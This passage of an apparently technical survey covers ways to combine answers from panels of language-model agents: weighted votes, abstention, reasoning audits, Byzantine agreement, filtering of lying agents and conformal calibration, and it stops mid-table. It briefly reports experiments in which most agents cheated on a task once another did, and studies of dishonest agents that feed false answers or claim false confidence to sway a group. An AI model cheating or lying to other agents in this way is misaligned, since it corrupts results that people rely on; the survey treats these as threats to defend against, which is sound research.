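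Warnings also worked in some of Vaid's experiments. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced the number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the cheat was already marked as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A simpler precaution is to collect every agent's vote before any agent can see another's. This prevents contagion during the vote, but it does not remove errors the models already share.

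### Weighted votes

A majority vote gives a weak agent as much influence as a strong one. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for a question with K options. An agent with accuracy x should have the weight

ln( (K − 1)x / (1 − x) ),

and the option with the largest total wins. An agent that guesses at random has x = 1/K and a weight of zero. If errors are independent given the correct answer, and an agent that errs is equally likely to choose any wrong option, no other rule based on the same votes is more accurate.

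With two options and three agents whose accuracies are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The first agent outweighs the other two together, so the weighted vote always matches its answer and is right 90% of the time, whereas a majority vote is right 87% of the time. A weighted vote does better than the best agent only if the others can jointly outvote it.

The collector needs labelled questions to measure these accuracies. A liar can answer them correctly to earn a high weight, then lie on the question that matters.

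Ai and colleagues also propose a rule that needs no labels. It uses second-order information, meaning how often each pair of agents gives the same answer across many questions. For each option, their rule, called Inverse Surprising Popularity, does the following:

1. It counts the votes for the option.
2. For each agent, it uses the record of past answers to predict how likely the agent would be to choose this option if another agent had answered differently than it did. It averages this over all the other agents.
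3. It adds up these predictions and subtracts the total from the vote count.

The option with the highest result wins. Suppose two of four agents are always right and the other two guess at random between two options. If both guessers pick the wrong option, the vote is tied. In their past answers, the first two agents always agree with each other, while each guesser agrees with any other agent half the time. The predicted votes add up to 5/3 for the correct option and 7/3 for the wrong one. Subtracting these from the two votes each option received gives 1/3 for the correct option and −1/3 for the wrong one, so the correct option wins. The rule is always right in this example, while a majority vote that breaks ties at random is right 7/8 of the time.

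The rule works here because agents that agree often are also accurate, but when agents share errors, those that agree most can be the least accurate. If the first two agents are replaced with identical copies of one guesser, and the other two with independent agents that are right 90% of the time, the copies always agree, while the accurate agents agree only 82% of the time. The rule then picks the copies' answer on every question and is right half the time, compared with 70% for a majority vote. Ai and colleagues extend their results to questions of varying difficulty, where harder questions make all agents more likely to err together, but they still assume that errors on any one question are independent.

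They tested the rule with four models on preferences between chatbot answers (UltraFeedback), exam questions (MMLU), and predictions of which women would drop out of a maternal health programme (ARMMAN). They also tried weights based on accuracies estimated without labels.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Second-order rule | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21% | 73.26% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
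| MMLU | 89.32% | 90.01% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| ARMMAN | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

Both methods beat the majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points, but on MMLU the best single model still scored higher than either. Kohli found a smaller gain from weighting nine judges by their measured accuracy, which raised the score on the main dataset from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across four datasets, the most successful stable method closed only 11% of the gap to independent judges.

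A collector can also change how many votes an answer needs. Li and Hai set this threshold according to the losses from wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a claim, which reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Accounting for the measured correlations removed another 3% of the original loss.

### Letting unsure agents abstain

Karge drops the assumption that every agent must vote. Before the decision, each agent answers a series of practice questions and learns after each one whether its answer was right. It then votes only if it is confident enough that its accuracy is above one half.

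The agent represents its belief about its accuracy as a beta distribution, whose two parameters are counts of correct and incorrect answers. An agent that starts with both counts at 1, then gets three questions right and two wrong, has counts of 4 and 3. The probability that its accuracy is above one half is then about 65%, so it votes if the threshold is 50% and abstains if the threshold is 75%.

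Suppose that 15 of 25 agents are right 70% of the time and the other ten are right 40% of the time. If all of them vote, the majority is right about 80% of the time. If practice leads the weaker ten to abstain, the majority is right 95% of the time. Karge proves a lower bound on the probability of a correct majority for a finite panel and shows that it approaches 1 as the panel grows.

The proof assumes that agents err independently, that their accuracy does not change, and that the practice questions resemble the final one. Karge tested the method only in simulations, without language models. It removes agents that are usually wrong, but not errors that usually reliable agents share. An agent with 90% accuracy will vote confidently on a question that misleads every agent. Liars can also ignore the rule and vote.

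Abstaining on individual questions can help more. In Kota's data, the independent vote was right on 97.9% of the questions where all three models agreed and their average confidence was above the median. Those questions made up 47% of the total, and a person could decide the rest. The 97.9% is an observed rate, not a guarantee, and Kota chose the cut-off using the same questions.

### Auditing the reasoning

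Weights and abstention can rarely recover a correct answer that only a few agents give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the difficulty was identifying which of the reported answers was correct.

In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to do this by comparing the agents' reasoning. Their system, AgentAuditor, splits each agent's explanation into steps and merges steps with similar embeddings to build a tree that branches where the agents disagree. At each branch, another model, the auditor, reads the steps that the agents share and the next few steps on each side, and picks the side whose reasoning is better supported. Yang and colleagues train the auditor on examples where the correct side sometimes has more agents and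 sometimes fewer, so that it does not learn to follow the majority.

AgentAuditor was on average 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote across four ways of organising the agents and four sets of mathematics and general knowledge questions. Asking a model to judge the complete answers was no better than voting. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, AgentAuditor found the correct answer in 65% of cases on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and in 82% on a set of competition problems.

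The agents had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so stronger models may benefit less. The method also has no bound on its error. It assumes that at least one agent reasons correctly and that the auditor can recognise this, which is more plausible for arithmetic than for a disputed fact. If the auditor shares the majority's misconception, it will probably choose the same wrong answer. The number of liars matters less than in a vote, but a single liar can decide the answer if the auditor misses the flaw in its argument.

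## Byzantine agreement without a trusted collector

Most of the rules so far rely on a trusted collector. When the agents belong to organisations that do not trust one another, there may be no such collector, and each agent has to gather the reports and apply the rule itself. A liar can then tell different agents different things. Suppose four honest agents are split two to two on whether to approve a payment, and a fifth agent tells two of them "yes" and the other two "no". All four apply the majority rule correctly, but two count three votes in favour and approve the payment, while the other two count three against and refuse it.

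Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) analysed this problem in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. They had in mind systems in which several processors run side by side and must agree on the time or a sensor reading, even if one breaks. Lamport recalls in a later note on the paper that people had generally assumed three processors were enough to tolerate one fault. The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals around an enemy city must all attack or all retreat, even though some are traitors.

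### Agreement, termination and validity

A protocol for Byzantine agreement must meet three conditions, which *Partial Synchrony for Free* (2024) states in their modern form:

- Agreement: no two honest agents decide on different outputs.
- Termination: every honest agent eventually decides.
- Strong validity: if all honest agents start with the same value, they decide on that value.

Without a validity condition, Byzantine agreement is trivial, because agents that always output the same preset value satisfy agreement and termination (*On the Validity of Consensus*, 2023).

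Pease and colleagues set a more detailed requirement, which they called interactive consistency. All honest agents must end up with the same list, which has one entry for every agent. The entry for each honest agent must be the value that agent really had, while the entry for a liar can be anything. The honest agents can then all apply the same rule to the list, such as a majority vote or a median, and get the same result.

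### Why three agents cannot tolerate one liar

Suppose agents A and B want to record C's estimate. Each hears it from C directly, and they also tell each other what C told them. Consider three cases:

- B is the liar. C's estimate is 15, and C tells both agents so, but B tells A that C said 20. Because C is honest, A must record 15.
- A is the liar. C's estimate is 20, and C tells both agents so, but A tells B that C said 15. Because C is honest, B must record 20.
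- C is the liar. C tells A 15 and B 20, and both pass on truthfully what they heard.

When C lies, A receives 15 from C and 20 from B, the same messages as when B lies, so it records 15. B receives 20 from C and 15 from A, the same messages as when A lies, so it records 20, and the two honest agents disagree.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because equally plausible ones have turned out to be wrong. Pease and colleagues give a full proof of the same conclusion for any number of message rounds.

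The limit for larger groups follows from the fact that three agents cannot tolerate one liar. Suppose some protocol let 3f agents tolerate f liars. Three agents could then run it by each simulating a third of the group. If one of the three lied, at most f of the simulated agents would be liars, so the protocol would still work, which contradicts the three-agent result. Byzantine agreement without signatures therefore requires n ≥ 3f + 1 agents. It takes four agents to tolerate one liar, seven to tolerate two, and 100 to tolerate 33.

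### How four agents do it

With four agents, two rounds of messages are enough. In the first round, each agent sends its value to the others. In the second round, each passes on what it heard. An agent then has three reports of every other agent's value, one direct and two second-hand. It records the value that appears in at least two of them, or a blank if all three differ.

Suppose A, B and C have the values 15, 17 and 19, and D lies by sending 40 to A and B but 10 to C. After the second round, each honest agent has two reports that D sent 40 and one that D sent 10, so all three record 40. D can also lie about A's value, but B has heard 15 from both A and C, so B records 15. The honest agents all end up with the list 15, 17, 19 and 40, though they may never find out that D lied. If D had sent three different values, all three would have recorded a blank for D.

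In general, the method of Pease and colleagues takes f + 1 rounds. After the first round, agents relay what they heard in the previous one, so the number of messages grows quickly. With ten agents and three liars, the version by Lamport and colleagues needs 3,609 messages to settle the value of one agent and 36,090 to settle all ten. Ordinary code can relay these messages with little computation, without involving a language model.

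Signatures change the limit because a liar can no longer misquote anyone. In the example with three agents, B could not claim that C said 20 without a message that C had signed. If C signs both 15 and 20, A and B can compare the two messages and see that C lied. Lamport and colleagues prove that, with unforgeable signatures, honest agents can agree on what each agent sent no matter how many agents lie.

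Strong validity still requires an honest majority, n ≥ 2f + 1. If half the agents start with "yes" and half with "no", and one half is lying, the honest agents cannot tell which, even if they all hold the same signed list.

### What a trusted collector changes

A trusted collector prevents a liar from causing this kind of disagreement, because each agent sends it a single report and everyone receives the same result. Rules that use a collector can therefore tolerate more liars than Byzantine agreement can. The filter for corrupted sources works as long as fewer than half of the agents lie, and Marzullo's method limits the width of its interval under the same condition. Among 25 agents, this means up to 12 liars, compared with eight for Byzantine agreement without signatures.

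The one-third limit concerns only whether honest agents can agree, but the result can become unreliable with a smaller share of liars. In a large majority vote, the tolerable share is below one third whenever the honest agents are less than 75% accurate.

A message board that shows every agent the same posts also prevents a dishonest agent from telling others different things. But someone has to run the board honestly, and agents may interpret the same post differently. Lamport and colleagues describe a similar problem in hardware, where a faulty device may send a signal so weak that some processors on a shared wire read it as 0 and others as 1. An ambiguous sentence could have the same effect on language models, so agents should answer with a number or choose from a fixed list of options when the question allows it.

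### How little validity promises

Strong validity applies only when all honest agents start with the same value. If four honest agents start with 15, 17, 19 and 17, a protocol may output 1,000 without violating it. Language models often start with different answers even when most of them are right. If ten honest agents are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they all start with the right answer only 35% of the time.

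Strong validity also does not require the common value to be true. Suppose a repair will take 30 days, but every honest agent believes it will take 17. Strong validity then requires the output to be 17, and a protocol that correctly output 30 would violate it. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method guarantees only that all processors use the same value. They also assume that working processors produce the same output from the same input, but language models often produce different outputs from the same input.

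A protocol can offer more if the agents first establish interactive consistency and then apply a rule with its own guarantee. For example, the agents could agree on a list of intervals and each compute the majority-vote set from it. The bound on this set's miss probability is the same as with a trusted collector. The agreement protocol ensures that the agents compute the same set, and a separate assumption about the honest agents' errors limits how often that set misses the true value.

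Other validity conditions restrict the output further. Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues (2025), in *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement*, describe validity as a set of allowed outputs that depends on the honest agents' inputs. Both the choice of set and the network affect how many liars a protocol can tolerate. Suppose a protocol must tolerate s liars when messages arrive on time and a liars when they may be delayed indefinitely. Any non-trivial validity condition then requires 2s + a < n, even with cryptographic tools such as signatures. For example, if 25 agents must handle indefinite delays only when nobody lies (a = 0), they can tolerate at most 12 liars when messages arrive on time. If they don't have to handle such delays at all, some validity conditions allow any number of liars below n.

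### Approximate agreement on a number

When the output is a number, the agents may not need to agree exactly. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) requires only that the honest agents' outputs lie within a chosen distance ε of one another. Its validity condition is more useful than strong validity when agents start with different values, because it keeps every honest output within the range of the honest agents' initial values.

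In each round, an agent does the following:

1. It sends its current value to everyone and collects n values, including its own. If an agent sends nothing, it fills in a default.
2. It discards the f lowest and the f highest values.
3. From the rest, it takes the lowest and every f-th value after that, and adopts their average as its new value.

No remaining value can be below the honest range. If one were, the f values discarded from the bottom would also be below that range, so at least f + 1 values would have come from liars. The same argument applies at the top.

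The midpoints of the five reported intervals are 15, 17, 19, 17 and 45. Let f = 1 and suppose the fifth agent is the liar. If it sends 45 to everyone, each honest agent discards 15 and 45 and averages 17, 17 and 19, so they all get 17.67 and agree after one round. The liar can delay agreement by sending 45 to the first two agents and 0 to the others.

| Agent | Current value | Value from the liar | Left after trimming | New value |
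|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 45 | 17, 17, 19 | 17.67 |
| 2 | 17 | 45 | 17, 17, 19 | 17.67 |
| 3 | 19 | 0 | 15, 17, 17 | 16.33 |
| 4 | 17 | 0 | 15, 17, 17 | 16.33 |

The honest values now span 1.33 instead of 4. Dolev and colleagues prove that, for five agents and one liar, the span shrinks at least threefold in every round, so the liar has slowed the agents down as much as it can. After four rounds, the values are within 0.05 of one another. With 100 agents, the span shrinks at least eightfold per round if f = 10 and at least twofold if f = 33.

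The one-third limit also applies to approximate agreement. Lamport and colleagues show this with a commander who orders an attack at 1:00 to mean "attack" and at 2:00 to mean "retreat". Suppose three generals could agree on the time to within ten minutes despite one traitor. A lieutenant whose time is 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one whose time is 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would ask the other lieutenant and copy its decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. The three generals would have reached exact agreement despite a traitor, which is impossible.

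Approximate agreement has a greater advantage when there is no limit on how long messages take. An agent that is slow to answer then looks the same as one that has failed, and no protocol that is certain to finish can reach exact agreement if even one agent may fail. A version of Dolev and colleagues' method still reaches approximate agreement, but it needs n ≥ 5f + 1. These limits could matter for language models, whose response times vary, unless the agents can safely set a deadline and treat late answers as missing.

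### Staying close to the median

An output within the honest range can still be a poor summary. If four honest agents report values near 17 and a fifth reports 45, any output from about 17 to 45 is allowed. *Byzantine Agreement with Interval Validity* (Melnyk and Wattenhofer, 2018) lets the agents aim for a particular position among the honest values, such as the median or the second highest, and requires the output to be within about f/2 positions of that position.

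One example is an auction in which ten bidders, three of them liars, bid $20, $1,000, $1,250, $1,300, $1,350, $1,400, $1,450, $1,500, $1,550 and $1,600, and want to find the fourth-lowest honest bid. If the liars made the three highest bids, the answer is $1,300. If they made the three lowest, it is $1,450. The honest bidders can't tell which bids are false, so they choose one in the middle, such as $1,400. That is the sixth-lowest honest bid in the first case and the third-lowest in the second, so it is at most two positions off.

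Without a collector, the liars can send different bids to different bidders, who may then choose different middle values. The bidders therefore exchange their choices, discard those that are too low or too high, and run an agreement protocol to settle on one value in the remaining range. This takes f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows as n³. Running a separate agreement protocol for every bid takes the same number of rounds, but the number of messages grows as n⁴.

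When four of 13 agents lie, the median of all the reports is at most two positions from the median of the nine honest values. How much this matters depends on the spacing of the reports. If the honest agents nearly agree, two positions may change a repair estimate by one or two days, but if they are split between 17 and 45 days, two positions may be enough to cross the gap.

### Language models that negotiate

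These guarantees assume that honest agents follow the protocol exactly. In recent experiments, language models must instead work out for themselves how to reach agreement.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave each honest agent a random starting number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a justification, saw everyone's proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The outcome counted as a valid consensus if all honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number.

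In 600 games without liars, 41.6% ended in valid consensus. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The overall rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. When the prompt did not mention that liars might be present, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of games instead of 59.1% and took about half as long. A simple program that had every agent adopt the lowest starting number would have succeeded every time.

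Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to a group of eight honest agents that used Qwen3-14B, and ran 25 games for each number of liars. Even one liar sharply reduced the success rate. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid result. Most failures were games that ran out of time, which violates the termination condition.

The game's rules may have contributed to this. With four liars among 12 agents, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round. The prompt also gave conflicting conditions for winning. One line required all agents to propose the same number, which a single liar can prevent, while another required this only of the honest agents.

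The liars also had to send the same message to everyone, so the honest agents never had to deal with a liar telling different agents different things, which is the difficulty behind the one-third limit. Their failures show how these models behave rather than what a protocol can achieve.

### Filtering what the models see

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether classical methods could help. They used 15 honest agents based on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and a varying number of liars, and again asked for a number from 0 to 50. Some liars tried to pull the honest agents' numbers up and others down. With 15 honest agents, the condition n ≥ 3f + 1 allows up to seven liars, but the agents often failed to agree when there were only two.

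To fix this, a program applied the trimming step from approximate agreement, removing the f lowest and f highest proposals before a model saw the rest. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed in ten trials of each setting. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

| Temperature | Filter | No liars | 2 liars | 4 liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 80% | 80% | 50% |
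| 0.3 | matches number of liars | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | none | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | matches number of liars | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | none | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | matches number of liars | – | 100% | 90% |

With ten trials per setting, the exact percentages mean little, but the benefit of the filter is clear. With six liars and no filter, the agents never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

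The filter also worked when it was set for more liars than there were. With f fixed at six, the agents agreed in every trial, whether there were zero, two or four liars. Without a filter, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of trials, respectively. When there are no liars, trimming six values from each end of 15 leaves only about three, all near the median, so the model has little influence on the result and the agreement is mostly due to the filter.

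The agents still reached agreement with more than seven liars, where no protocol can guarantee it. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the most damaging liars possible. The liars in this test did not know about the filter and pushed toward the ends of the scale, where it removes values. Each liar also broadcast one proposal per round instead of sending different numbers to different agents. Anand and Pappas note that liars could evade the filter by keeping their proposals inside the honest range.

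The filter helped less in a network where agents could communicate with only some of the others. That network met the theoretical condition for tolerating up to four liars, and its agents usually agreed without the filter.

### What "85.7% faulty" means

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method called CP-WBFT works when six of seven agents (85.7%) are "Byzantine". This seems far beyond the one-third limit.

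In CP-WBFT, every agent has a confidence score. An agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident than itself. The system then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. In one version, the models state their own confidence. In the other, a program trained on answers labelled as right or wrong estimates it from a model's internal activations.

The six "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that tried to answer correctly. In the version with stated confidence, they ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the honest agent ran on GPT-4o mini. In the other version, they ran on Llama 3 and the honest agent ran on Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters. None of the six lied about its confidence or told different agents different things. Each test used only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues picked because strong models did well on them and weak models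 did badly.

Many of the faulty agents' answers were correct. In one test on school mathematics, where agents stated their confidence and could all communicate with each other, 70% of all initial answers were right. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six faulty agents must have been right at least 65% of the time. On a set of safety questions, where 26% of the initial answers were right, the same version reached a final accuracy of only 30%.

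The version that reads activations did much better, going from only one correct agent in seven at the start to all seven by the end. But this method needs a trusted program that can look inside every model and a probe trained to recognise correct answers, and Byzantine agreement assumes neither.

Another difference is that Zheng and colleagues counted correct answers, whereas the one-third limit concerns agreement among honest agents. When six of seven agents are faulty, the remaining agent would satisfy agreement and strong validity by ignoring the others and keeping its own answer, because there is no other honest agent to disagree with.

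The comparison with "traditional" agents, which tolerated only two or three faulty members, has a similar problem. The traditional agents gave preset answers, while the language models in the faulty role could be right and could correct themselves.

### Judging other agents' answers

A single liar can defeat the version with stated confidence by claiming complete certainty. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this attack and proposed an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent judges the answers it receives:

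1. Every agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores those too, ignoring any confidence they claim.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to F of the lowest.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and revises its own answer or keeps it.

The agents repeated this for six rounds. The table shows the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after communication, in networks where every agent could reach every other. Each group had four strong agents, two weaker honest ones and one liar, except the group in the last row, which had four strong agents and three liars. The liars sent answers from a weak model and claimed a confidence of 1.

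| Test | Strong model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Self-Anchored Consensus prevented the collapse, but in four of the five tests the strong agents would have done slightly better on their own. The weaker agents often improved, with their accuracy on MATH-500 rising from 42% to 55%.

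Lee and colleagues also prove a guarantee for networks in which not every agent can reach every other. If the network is well enough connected and each agent has at most F unreliable neighbours, every answer that an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The agent assigns these scores, so the guarantee depends on how well it judges answers. An unreliable agent can get a wrong answer kept by making it convincing, and Lee and colleagues tested only unreliable agents that replayed a weak model's answers. They also note that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own mistake. The method does not guarantee that the reliable agents end up with the same answer.

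*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which some agents write answers and others score them on five criteria. A reliable broadcast protocol ensures that all honest evaluators receive the same scores. They then compute the geometric median of each answer's scores, so they all choose the same winner. No agent acts as leader, so dishonest agents cannot delay the result by taking that role.

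DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult exam questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two voting methods. Jo and Park assumed that each voting method would select an answer at a fixed, lower position in DecentLLMs' own ranking, rather than running full versions of the methods.

Another test, on a single question, added lying evaluators to eight honest ones. The system chose a correct answer with up to six liars but a liar's answer with seven, although eight of the 15 evaluators were honest. This is consistent with the earlier bound for the geometric median, which allows seven bad scores out of 15 to put the result about twice as far from the right score as the furthest honest score. The honest majority did not protect the ranking because the honest evaluators disagreed widely, with scores from 19 to 100 for one answer.

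## Guarantees from labelled test cases

The guarantees so far rest on assumptions about individual agents, such as how often they err, how strongly their errors correlate or how many of them lie. A collector that has past cases with known answers does not need these assumptions. It can treat the whole panel, including the rule that combines the reports, as a black box, measure how far its past answers were from the truth, and adjust new answers accordingly.

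### Split conformal prediction

The standard method is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, credit it to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. It uses a calibration set, which consists of m labelled cases that played no part in building the panel. For intervals, the steps are as follows:

1. Fix the panel and the rule that combines its reports.
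2. Run the panel on each calibration case and record a score, the distance by which the true value lies outside the combined interval. If the true value lies inside, the score is minus the distance to the nearer end.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this score q.
4. For a new case, run the panel and move both ends of its interval outward by q, or inward if q is negative.

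Suppose a collector takes the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends, which gives [13, 22] for the five reports. The panel has estimated the length of nine earlier repairs, with scores of −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 11 days. For 80% coverage, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest score is 6, so the new interval is [7, 28]. For 90% coverage, k = 9 and the interval is [2, 33]. If the repair takes 30 days, only the second interval contains it, although none of the five agents reported anything close to it. For 95% coverage, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the method returns the whole line, and a finite interval would need at least 19 cases.

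The new repair also has a score, still unknown. If the ten cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It is therefore among the eight smallest with probability 80%, and when it is, the true value lies in the widened interval. If no two scores are equal, coverage is exactly k/(m + 1).

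This argument requires no assumption about how the agents err. All five may be runs of one model, and three may give false answers to every question, as long as they do the same in the calibration cases. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) applies the argument to repeated samples from one model. The question-answer pairs must be exchangeable, but the samples for one question need not be independent. The intervals are still valid when the agents' errors are strongly correlated, though they may be too wide to be useful.

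The collector must choose the combining rule without looking at the calibration scores. If it tries several rules on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smallest errors there, those errors will tend to be smaller than the errors on new cases, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Coverage on average and coverage for one calibration set

The 90% in such a guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the collector might have drawn. In practice the collector draws one set and uses the resulting q for every later case, so coverage on those cases may stay below 90%. When cases are independent draws from one distribution and scores have no ties, coverage varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution with a variance of about α(1 − α)/(m + 2). With α = 0.1, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points for 100 calibration cases and 6 points for 20. Ramos,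 Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, give the example of 30 cases, for which coverage falls below 85% for about 15% of calibration sets and below 80% for about 4%.

A PAC-style guarantee limits the risk of an unlucky calibration set by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set, coverage on later cases is at least 1 − α. The collector can achieve this by taking a larger score as q. With 100 cases and α = 0.1, the ordinary method uses the 91st smallest score, and coverage is below 90% for 45% of calibration sets. Using the 96th smallest score reduces this to 2.4%. At the same α, the average guarantee requires only nine cases, but the PAC-style guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires at least 29, because with fewer, even the largest score gives coverage below 90% for more than 5% of calibration sets.

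Alternatively, the collector can keep the ordinary method and accept a small shortfall. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the bound

P( coverage ≤ 1 − α − Δ ) ≤ exp(−2mΔ²),

which has the same form as Hoeffding's inequality. About 600 cases are enough to keep coverage above 85% with 95% probability. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits the first result of this kind for split conformal prediction to Vovk in 2012.

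The PAC-style guarantee requires independent cases, while the average guarantee requires only exchangeable ones. Suppose only ten repairs exist and the collector picks nine at random for calibration. The ten are exchangeable, so the interval for the last one has 80% coverage on average. But the choice of nine determines which repair remains, so the coverage given those nine is either 0% or 100%.

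Both guarantees also hold only on average over questions. If a panel's intervals contain the correct answer for 99% of easy questions and 81% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, its coverage is 90%. A collector that needs 90% coverage on hard questions has to calibrate on them separately, which requires enough labelled hard questions.

### Calibrating a panel of judges

Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, applies the method to language models that rate summaries and written reasoning on a scale from 1 to 5. The true value is a human rating. The three judges are GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the method calibrates twice:

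1. On 40% of the data, it computes a conformal interval for each judge.
2. It averages the judges' lower ends and upper ends, with more weight for judges that have agreed with the others in the past.
3. On another 10% of the data, it measures how far the human ratings lie outside the averaged interval and widens the interval accordingly.

The other half of the data is for testing. Liu proves that the final interval contains the human rating with probability at least 1 − α. The standard proof applies because a weighted average with fixed weights is another black box. The weights increase with agreement rather than accuracy, so two judges with the same bias may outweigh an accurate third, but the second calibration would then produce a wider interval.

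The reported coverage is often well below what the theorem guarantees, and it is close to the plain average of the three judges' separate results. The table gives four examples with a target of 90%. CQR, CHR, LVD and Boosted LCP are different ways of computing each judge's interval.

| Method and data | Three judges separately | Their average | Combined panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQR, consistency of summaries | 94.16%, 93.88%, 93.10% | 93.71% | 93.7% |
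| LVD, GSM8K | 89.57%, 90.63%, 90.13% | 90.11% | 90.3% |
| Boosted LCP, DROP | 85.40%, 85.46%, 85.75% | 85.54% | 85.6% |
| CHR, CosmosQA | 73.06%, 76.50%, 72.65% | 74.07% | 74.0% |

In 54 of the 56 comparisons of this kind, the combined figure is within 0.4 percentage points of the average, and the largest difference is one point.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 74.0%. CosmosQA has about 200 cases, so the second calibration uses about 20. Coverage from a single set of 20 varies a lot, but Liu averages over 30 random splits, which should bring the result within two or three points of 90%. The random splits also make the cases exchangeable, so the theorem's condition holds. Omitting the correction for m + 1 and using the plain 90% quantile of the 20 scores would lower expected coverage only to about 86%.

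The widths suggest the same problem. Averaging the ends of several intervals gives an interval of average width, which the second calibration should then widen wherever coverage is too low. But for CHR on CosmosQA, the judges' average width is 2.55 points and the combined width is 2.54. It looks as if either the second calibration had no effect or the panel's results were simply averages of the three judges' separate results.

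The single-judge figures match those in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) to the second decimal, although Sheng and colleagues calibrated on 50% of the data instead of 40%. They suggest that the small datasets caused the low coverage on reasoning tasks. In theory, though, a small calibration set makes coverage more variable without lowering its average, so something else may have gone wrong in the single-judge intervals too.

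None of this contradicts the theorem, but the experiments do not show that the method achieves the coverage it guarantees. Liu also concludes that several judges are more robust because the panel avoids the lowest coverage of any single judge. The experiments give little support to this conclusion, because an average of three different numbers is always above the lowest one.

Sheng and colleagues introduced a step that rounds the intervals outward to possible ratings. It raises the panel's coverage for CHR on CosmosQA to 83.7%, which is still below 90%. The methods that reach 90% on that dataset often return intervals that span most of the scale. CQR's combined intervals, for example, have 95.5% coverage, but their average width is 3.46 on a scale 4 points long.

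### Acting only when one answer remains

For multiple-choice questions, the calibrated result is a set of options instead of an interval. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of this set to decide whether a panel may act without a person. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) discuss a question over four rounds and state a probability for every option in each round. The method, conformal social choice, averages these probabilities. A calibration case's score is 1 minus the average probability of its correct option. The set for a new question contains every option whose average probability is at least 1 − q. If the set has one option, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them, and if it is empty, a person reviews the whole question.

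The threshold varies with how reliable the panel is in each subject. With α = 5%, an option needed an average probability of 26% in the last round to enter the set in mathematics, but only 0.3% in law. On average, the sets contained 1.01 of the ten options in mathematics and 6.91 in law. Coverage ranged from 93.0% to 97.6% across all tests and rounds.

In practice, one would stop the discussion once the set has a single option. The next table compares this rule with stopping once all three models agree. Both accuracy columns leave out questions that the system settled only in the last round.

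| Subject | Share deferred to a person | Accuracy when one option remains | Accuracy when all models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
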